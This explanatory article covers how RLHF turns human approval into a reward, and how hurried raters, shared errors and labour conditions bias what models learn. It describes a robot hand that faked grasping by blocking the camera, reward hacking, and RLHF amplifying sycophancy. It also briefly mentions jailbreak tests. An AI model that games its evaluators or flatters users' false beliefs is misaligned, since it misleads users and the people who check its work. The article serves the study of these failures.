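# Human approval as a proxy objective: how raters and labelling conditions shape what AI models learn

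## How human approval becomes a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. It is used mainly on language models, the systems behind chat assistants, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time. A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. It learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning skill this way, but it doesn't learn to answer well consistently, because the writing also contains wrong and unhelpful answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it half the time.

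Developers' true objective is for models to give answers that are correct, honest and useful. A computer can check this for some tasks, such as by running a program's tests, but nobody has a formula for judging advice or a summary of a long document. So developers use human approval as a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the true one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the resulting data as "the proxy signal we use to tune our models".

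### From a choice between two answers to a score

The method is built on comparisons. A model answers the same prompt twice, and a rater (a person who judges model answers) picks the better answer. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

Some early projects had raters give marks out of ten instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave up on a scale from 1 to 10 because two good raters would use it differently and everyone's marks drifted as the model changed. Comparisons also let people teach things they can recognise but can't easily specify. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. A scoring formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

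The standard recipe for language models comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The resulting model is the base policy, meaning the language model before it is trained against human approval. Raters then ranked sets of four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices.

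Next comes the reward model, a second language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of text. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, the reward. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and the sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the odds of a win.

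Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. Answer A is one line with the right year, 1869. Answer B is a friendly, well-organised paragraph that gives 1859, the year digging began. A hundred raters compare the two without looking anything up, and 73 of them pick B. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula predicts that split, which happens when B's reward is higher by ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1. Rewards of 0.2 for A and 1.2 for B would work, and so would 5.2 and 6.2, because the formula uses only the difference. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards, and a high one doesn't show that an answer is right.

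Real projects rarely collect a hundred votes on one pair. Ouyang and colleagues collected a single label on most comparisons to save money. The reward model combines raters' opinions across thousands of different pairs that share a feature, such as pairing a short, plain answer with a long, polished one.

### Training against the reward

Once the reward model exists, training can continue for a while without raters. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT's training at this stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

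Left to itself, this process runs off the rails. Ziegler and colleagues tried it with an automatic sentiment classifier in the raters' place and no restraint on the model, and got text like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base policy, and train the model to maximise

r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_base(answer))

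where the two p's are the probabilities that the new model and the base policy assign to the answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a β of 0.05. At that setting, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the base policy pays about 0.12 in reward. The penalty keeps some variety in the answers, and it keeps the model near the sort of text on which the reward model has had practice.

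Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the answer with the highest reward. Raising N increases the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process pushes towards high rewards. There is no pressure at N = 1, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised N to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers still use best-of-N because N is easy to adjust, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relies on it.

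Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation uses the same preference labels without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, making each chosen answer more likely and each rejected answer less likely, relative to the base policy.

### Truth, approval and predicted approval

The process involves three easily confused quantities: the true objective, the approval of real raters, and the reward model's prediction of that approval. Of the three, the language model trains only on the prediction.

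In the Suez example, A is better by the true objective, but raters prefer B by 73 votes to 27. Suppose the reward model has learned from other comparisons to overvalue length, and scores B ahead by 2 instead of 1. It then predicts 88 votes for B. A language model trained on these scores inherits two separate errors. The raters favoured B because they didn't know the date, and the reward model overestimated their preference for B because it overvalued length.

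Stiennon and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts human approval. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened a summary, human judges preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the team trained summarisers increasingly hard against an early reward model, raters liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually preferred the ones with lower rewards.

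Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in an experiment without human raters. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and tracked the gold score as optimisation pressure grew. Because this design defines the gold model's approval as the truth, the experiment helps explain failures to predict approval but cannot show what happens when raters approve of the wrong thing.

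The same limit applies to the usual quality check on reward models, which measures how often they predict a rater's choice. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted correctly 72.4% of the time for raters whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% for other raters. That is respectable, given that the raters themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But a reward model could score perfectly on this test while reproducing every mistake the raters make. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the subject, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

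The gap between truth and approval is harder to measure, because someone has to know the truth. Part of the gap comes from raters' ignorance, as with the canal, and part from how the labelling is set up. InstructGPT's raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what those people wanted. Their instructions also put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The developers knew about this mismatch and accepted it for the time being.

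Approval can still be a useful target. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can catch fabrications on these tasks by reading the text, so they had a good chance of approving the accurate answers.

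### Random error and shared error

The effect of labelling mistakes depends on whether raters make them independently. Random errors, such as hitting the wrong key, getting distracted or breaking a near-tie on a whim, largely cancel out over many labels because they point in no common direction. Christiano and colleagues' model of the rater assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Stiennon and colleagues saw random error shrink when they combined raters' judgments. A single rater agreed with the researchers' own choice 72% of the time, and the majority view of three raters agreed 77% of the time.

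Shared errors bias raters' labels in the same direction. If most people take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, their labels will repeat that mistake, and a larger dataset only reinforces it in the reward model. Tone is then a surface cue, an easily seen feature that raters use instead of checking the content. The next section explains mathematically why such errors survive averaging and even grow in training. Both kinds of error appeared early in the method's history, and the shared kind caused the more memorable problems.

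### The robot hand and the copying summarisers

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors typically took three to five seconds over each comparison. OpenAI's announcement of the work, but not the paper, describes the project's best-known failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

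Anyone watching through that camera was liable to make the same mistake, so hiring more raters would presumably not have helped. The researchers instead solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

Ziegler and colleagues found a subtler case two years later. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels in which a rater chose the best of four summaries. They called the results "smart copiers". The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, and its skill lay mostly in skipping the preamble.

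Raters preferred the trained model's copied summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. A majority of three raters decided each comparison, so the preference persisted despite averaging across raters. An even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the source, beat the trained model on both datasets.

The raters' instructions help to explain this, because they warned against information that didn't appear in the source but never mentioned copying. A copied sentence nearly always passes that test, and a rater can quickly see that it is copied. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that raters who mainly checked for copying could work quickly, and wrote of "a mismatch" between the quality they had wanted and the quality the raters had judged. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the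 hired raters less than half the time. The researchers noticed these problems late because labels went into training as they arrived, and the model had often trained on a weak rater's labels before anyone identified that rater.

Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

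For the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with raters. They collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. New raters went through paid training, where for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team paid by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and let the weakest performers go. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which revealed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. On a set of comparisons that both groups judged, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

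The better treatment of raters may not fully explain the better summaries that followed, because the team also used larger models and first trained them to imitate human-written summaries. In the 2019 experiments, that initial training alone had cut wholesale copying to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news.

The comparison is cleaner without trained models. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, raters working on a filtered version of the same data gave such simple extracts poor marks. The later project also held summaries to a stricter length, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the way researchers handled raters mattered. On news articles, the 2020 raters still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked by hand. Some of what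 looked like rater error in 2019 was probably due to weak reference summaries.

### Human labels in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human labels alone at this stage of training. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change year by year in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2022 and 2023 the recipe was the InstructGPT pipeline. By 2024 open recipes had added reinforcement learning on automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, while closed laboratories ran many rounds of RLHF. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central, and the recipes of 2026 train many specialist models and merge them into one. Developers also use language models, called AI judges, to compare or score answers in place of human raters.

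The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still calls RLHF a crucial tool, though now within a broader suite of methods. Human labels now go to different tasks than before. By Lambert's account, developers turn to preferences "when there is no right answer", as when choosing the better of two poems. One could add the many questions that have a right answer no program can check. The remaining human labels are therefore concentrated where it is hardest to tell whether the raters got it right.

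Some of this labour has become highly skilled. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers, working through the contractor Snorkel AI, give feedback to improve Anthropic's coding tool. Two of them told Business Insider they earn $280 per task. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000 and says much of the data in the first batches is thrown away.

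The laboratories disclose little beyond this. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the whole process, because very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer gathered it, and laboratories don't normally publish their instructions to raters. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later took them down. In a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic writes that workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and makes some general commitments on pay and working conditions. In Anthropic's card for the later Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on the same page.

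*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of a series that grades AI developers on disclosure, reports that in 2023 every company it covered was opaque about data labour. In 2024 several clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, but this gives no information about the companies that do. There seems to be no public figure for how much of any frontier model's training signal comes from human raters.

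## Why shared labelling errors survive averaging and grow in training

Suppose a large pool of raters compares two answers to the same question. Answer A is correct and plain, and answer B is wrong but confident. Three quarters of the raters are hurried, so they judge mostly by tone and prefer A only 30% of the time. The rest check the content carefully and prefer A 90% of the time. These numbers are invented to trace a single mistake from the labels through the reward model to the trained language model.

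### Guesses cancel out

If the hurried raters simply guessed, they would pick A half the time, and A would win 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that to a reward lead of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. Careful raters alone would have given A a lead of 2.20, so guessing shrinks A's lead, but it can't put B ahead as long as some careful raters remain in the pool. Extra labels also make A's lead easier to detect, because the typical sampling error in A's share of wins falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 labels to half a point with 10,000.

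Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters if the noise in people's judgements is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. A distracted rater's errors roughly meet that condition, but the errors of a rater who overrates confident answers don't, because their size depends on the answer.

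Some evidence suggests that random labelling errors cancel out at scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a large reward model in place of raters and added noise that flipped 33.6% of its 300,000 labels. Reward models trained on the noisy labels still improved with more data, along roughly the same curve as without the noise. The noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of the flips were presumably on pairs of responses with nearly equal scores, where a wrong label does the least harm.

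### Errors in one direction do not

If the hurried raters go by tone again, A wins only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45% of comparisons, and its reward ends up ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, lower than B's. More labels only make B's lead more certain. Majority voting makes the error worse, since a panel of three raters drawn from this pool picks A 43% of the time and a panel of 101 picks it about 16% of the time. If the hurried raters had guessed, the same panels would have picked A 65% and 98% of the time.

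The general formula averages over the conditions that raters work in:

p(A preferred to B) = E_s[sigmoid(r(A|s) − r(B|s))]

Here s is a rater's condition (careful or hurried, in the example), r(A|s) is the score a rater in that condition gives to A, and E_s is the average over the pool. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use this formula to ask what happens if distressing work changes raters' preferences.

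The reward model fits the average and nothing else. For each pair, training minimises

−p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

where p is the share of raters who prefer A and q is the share that the reward model predicts. The minimum lies at q = p. The best possible reward model, trained on unlimited labels, therefore predicts 45% for this pair. A reward model that predicted 90%, in line with the careful raters, would do worse on its own training data and on the usual accuracy check.

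Hurried raters can shift the average even if each works alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this from a second problem: raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may make correlated judgements. Correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the dataset less informative than the same number of independent judgements would be. In their illustration, 1,000 raters working in clusters of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Their paper is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters or shown that distress shifts their labels.

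In the two-answer example, B overtakes A only when more than two thirds of the raters are hurried. Below that point, the error still shrinks A's lead, which weakens the training signal towards the correct answer.

### From a small lead to a common mistake

Training against the reward, with a penalty for leaving the base policy, has a known ideal solution. The new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

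(probability under the base policy) × exp(β × reward)

Here β stands for optimisation pressure. It is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. (Papers on RLHF use the same letter for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

Suppose the base policy gives the wrong answer B 20% of the time, so the odds of B are 1 to 4. A reward lead of 0.20 multiplies those odds by about 2.7 at β = 5 and by 7.4 at β = 10, which raises B's share to about 41% and 65% respectively. If the hurried raters had guessed instead, the same training would have cut B's share to about 3% at β = 5 and to less than half a percent at β = 10.

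The growth comes from the exponential, which can make a slight bias matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case where a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 percentage points. The overall preference moves by only three points, from 50% to 53%, and the reward difference by about 0.12. With the penalty of 0.05 that OpenAI used for its 2020 summarisers, which corresponds to β = 20, that difference would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 11. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, so this figure is at the upper end of what to expect.

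### The conditions for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this reasoning into theorems. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The theorems concern a narrow form of it, in which the model's answer endorses a false belief implied by the user's message.

Their main theorem gives the exact change in how often a behaviour occurs:

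change = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

For each answer, g is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, r is its reward, and Z is the average of exp(β × r). The covariance is over the base policy's answers, and it is positive when the behaviour and a high reward tend to occur together. In the running example at β = 5, the covariance is 0.276 and Z is 1.345. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.205, the rise from 20% to 41%. The theorem isn't specific to sycophancy and would apply equally to long or bulleted answers.

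When optimisation is weak (small β), the exponential is close to a straight line and the condition becomes simpler. The behaviour grows if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. At β = 0.5, this approximation gives the wrong answer a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.20, or 1.6 percentage points, compared with an exact gain of 1.7.

Best-of-N selection has a theorem of its own:

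change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is an answer's rank, expressed as the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher. It depends only on the order of the rewards, not on how far apart they are. With just two possible answers, the system returns B whenever at least one of the N samples is B, which happens 67% of the time at N = 5 and 89% at N = 10, whether B's reward lead is 0.20 or 2.

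To link raters' choices to the reward, Shapira and colleagues pair every agreeing answer with every correcting one. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), then average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing answers minus that for correcting ones. Agreement then grows under weak optimisation exactly when the average is positive. In the running example, with B as the agreeing answer, the average is 0.20.

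The average log-odds can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat their corrections 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the more frequent narrow wins. Weak optimisation would then reduce agreement.

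Real preferences never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the theorem allows for some error. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by one percentage point on average, any bias above 0.11 still guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement. If the average error is two points, the threshold rises to 0.22, and a bias of 0.20 is no longer enough to guarantee the gap. The gap may still exist, but Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where a clear bias towards agreement produces a reward that slightly favours correction.

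Raters may lean towards agreement because they find an agreeable answer kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

### When training does not amplify the error

Training substantially amplifies a shared rater error only when the base policy is unsure of the answer. The change in a yes-or-no behaviour is proportional to the share of answers that show it times the share that don't, which is close to zero when the base policy is confident. If the base policy gives the wrong answer once in a thousand times, the reward lead from the running example raises this to fewer than three in a thousand at β = 5. The odds grow by the same factor as before, but from a much lower starting point. In the idealised theory,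 training can't produce an answer that the base policy would never give. Shared rater errors therefore do the most damage on questions where the model is unsure, which are often the questions on which users most need a correction.

Amplification also fails when the reward favours the correct answer. Its direction can even change as the pressure increases, because strong optimisation depends more on the few highest-scoring answers than on the average. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while corrections usually get 0 but one in ten gets 5. Corrections have the lower average, 0.5, so mild training at β = 0.1 makes the model more agreeable. At β = 1, the high-scoring corrections dominate and the model becomes less agreeable than it was before training. The opposite change can happen when a few unusually charming agreements outscore everything else, and a check on average rewards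 would miss both cases.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They ask for the smallest change to the trained model that keeps it from agreeing more often than the base policy did, and the answer is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m1/m0))

where m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(β × r) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the running example λ is 0.20, exactly the lead that B had gained from the hurried raters, and the share of wrong answers stays at 20%.

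The penalty undoes the harm done by training, but it doesn't make the model better than it was before training. It also needs a detector that identifies when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

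### How often the reward tilts towards agreement

Their experiments test a different part of the theory. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user. For example, a question about whether muscle can turn into fat was followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

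Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. Under best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose with N on these prompts and fell on the rest, as predicted. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The link from reward to behaviour looks solid, though the best-of-N result is close to what the theorem guarantees. The evidence for the 30–40% figure is weaker. The instruction to agree also produced a more encouraging style, and the experiment didn't control for length or warmth, so the reward models may partly have been rewarding the style. The reward models are also small by current standards. Because the study didn't measure raters' preferences, it can't show how much of the tilt came from raters rather than from the reward models' failure to distinguish true answers from false ones.

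### Reward overoptimisation

Older research looks at errors that the reward model itself adds. Gao and colleagues call the eventual fall in their gold score overoptimisation and connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The score's rise and fall follow simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the base policy's. Then

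best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a sets the early gains and b sets how fast they erode. Best-of-N therefore peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random error explains part of this. If a reward is the true value plus independent noise, picking the answer with the highest reward partly means picking one whose noise happens to be high. When the noise varies as much as the true value does, only half of any apparent gain is real. But under standard assumptions about the noise, the real half keeps growing, so noise alone makes gains smaller than they appear but doesn't cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to training that takes the model beyond the kind of answers the reward model has learned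 to judge. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced its decline. The penalty for moving away from the base policy acted like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy.

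*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of data to the theory. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. K should therefore grow with log M, because allowing more divergence than that risks optimising errors in the reward.

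Training directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4 to judge the results. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

This kind of overoptimisation eventually lowers raters' approval, which serves as a warning. The hurried-rater example lacks that warning because the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. As training makes B more common, approval from the same pool keeps rising while correctness falls from the first step, so a team waiting for approval to peak would keep training. Periodically collecting fresh labels, a common defence, should reduce the decline shown in Gao and colleagues' curves, but fresh labels from the same hurried pool would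 still favour B by 55 to 45.

### When the reward model cannot see who is judging

Hurry is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's income, mood or instructions would also count. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to the other answers in the comparison set.

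Averaging can let an error shared by a minority of raters decide the ranking. Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, where C is as confident as B but contains more mistakes. Careful raters, who make up 60% of the group, always rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40% judge by polish and always rank B first, C second and A last. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its average is 70%. A reward model that ranks answers by average win rate therefore places B above A, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Without C in the dataset, A would have come first, so the effect of a shared error depends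 partly on which answers the developer chooses to compare.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. Yet its average value is high, because it only slightly inconveniences the majority and could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. They prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Giving less weight to strong feelings also has a benefit, since it limits the influence of people with extreme views.

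They also tested hidden context on real labels. In one of Anthropic's public datasets, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

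Their proposed fix is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range when raters disagree. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the figure to 13.4%, with a small loss in accuracy on helpfulness. Without this cautious rule, predicting a range didn't help, and the figure was 32.1%. The method also depends on raters disagreeing. If they all make the same mistake, the range stays narrow and the cautious rule has little effect.

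### Values and mistakes leave the same labels

No algorithm can determine from the 45% alone that hurried raters caused it, because several quite different pools of raters can produce that number. Three quarters of the raters may have missed the error in B. They may instead have noticed it and cared more about a readable answer. Or every rater may find the choice nearly even and pick A 45% of the time. A developer should correct for the first pool, should perhaps respect the second pool's preference, and can treat the third as noise.

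In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out how much of this ambiguity better data can remove. They prove that anonymous labels that force a choice between two answers determine the average preference, but not whether disagreement reflects noise, lasting differences between raters, or forced choices by people who had no preference. When two of these explanations imply the same average, any test that uses only those labels to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

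Asking the same rater twice helps distinguish a lasting split between raters from near-indifference. In the running example, two different raters disagree 49.5% of the time. If each rater is always careful or always hurried, the same rater contradicts an earlier choice only 36% of the time. The difference measures the lasting split, and it would be zero if everyone were close to indifferent. An option to abstain identifies the people with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on synthetic data, and the method assumes that careful raters stay careful and hurried raters stay hurried. If the same person is careful on Monday and hurried on Friday, part of the split will look like noise.

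*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden types of rater in a mixed pool, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. Repeats and rankings both work by linking several judgements from one person, which anonymous comparisons don't do.

Even a perfect map of the rater types would not show which answers are mistakes. A hurried rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy and an attentive one who values confidence can give identical answers every time, including when items are repeated or ranked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine what someone wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it, even if we favour simpler explanations. To separate the two, someone has to add an assumption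 about what counts as a mistake.

That assumption is easy to defend when the answer is a date that anyone can look up, but harder when raters are choosing the better of two poems. In either case, it has to be based on something outside the labels, such as checked answers or an experiment that gives the same raters more time and records which choices they change.

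## Time limits, quotas and pay

Raters often hurry because of how their employers organise the work. Employers decide how long a comparison should take, track how long it does take, and choose whether to pay for any extra minutes.

### How a time limit changes a judgement

Suppose a rater compares two long answers, each with ten factual claims. Answer A is plain and correct, while answer B is better written but gets one claim wrong. Reading both takes three minutes, and checking a claim takes another minute. A rater who finds the mistake picks A. A rater who misses it goes by the writing and picks B 70% of the time. With these invented numbers, the time limit alone decides which answer earns the higher reward:

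| Time limit | Claims checked, out of 20 | Chance of finding the mistake | Raters who pick A | A's reward lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 10% | 37% | −0.53 |
| 9 minutes | 6 | 30% | 51% | +0.04 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 50% | 65% | +0.62 |

Raters can spot a typo, a messy layout or a rude tone while reading, so they can penalise these faults under almost any time limit. Other faults take longer to find. Catching a wrong date requires a search, catching a misquotation requires checking the source, and catching a subtle bug may require half an hour of running code. Raters miss faults that take more time to check than the limit leaves after reading. Those working under the same limit miss much the same faults, so this is a shared error.

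Lack of knowledge has a similar effect to lack of time. A cardiologist may notice a wrong dose at a glance, while a layperson would need to look it up and might not know to do so.

Under a tight time limit, some raters judge on style. Others guess, which adds random error, and still others skip the task or finish it in unpaid time.

### What raters report

The most detailed recent account of US conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Employers gave 69% of respondents an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these workers said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. An estimate like this works as a quota, since five minutes per task means 12 tasks an hour.

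A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the contractor Scale AI, said they had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A contractor on Google projects fact-checked all day at five minutes a task. Another recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling workers, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the estimated time was too short, and a third often did so every week. Skipping a task avoids a rushed label from that rater, but the longest comparisons may then go to the raters most willing to rush them.

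Much of the work other than labelling was unpaid. About a quarter of respondents received no pay for training, and 53% received none for project qualification tests. Only 14% found their employer's performance measures completely clear. Employers had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, mostly without pay.

According to the report, 87% of respondents "regularly" receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this headline figure counts everyone except those who answered "never". A smaller share, 46%, said it happened at least several times a week.

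The survey spread through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Its percentages also combine responses from search raters, writers, AI trainers and internet safety evaluators. It is good evidence that these conditions exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are among people who rank model answers.

In 2023, contracted raters of Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer and earned from $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In September 2025, WIRED reported that more than 200 Google contractors had been dismissed amid a dispute over pay and conditions. According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), which cites WIRED's account, raters employed directly by the contractor GlobalLogic earned $28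 to $32 an hour, while those hired through its subcontractors earned $18 to $22. Tom's Hardware adds that the "super raters" among them needed a master's degree or a PhD, and that some feared they were training an AI replacement. Raters with so little job security have good reason to meet a time target even when they think it is unrealistic.

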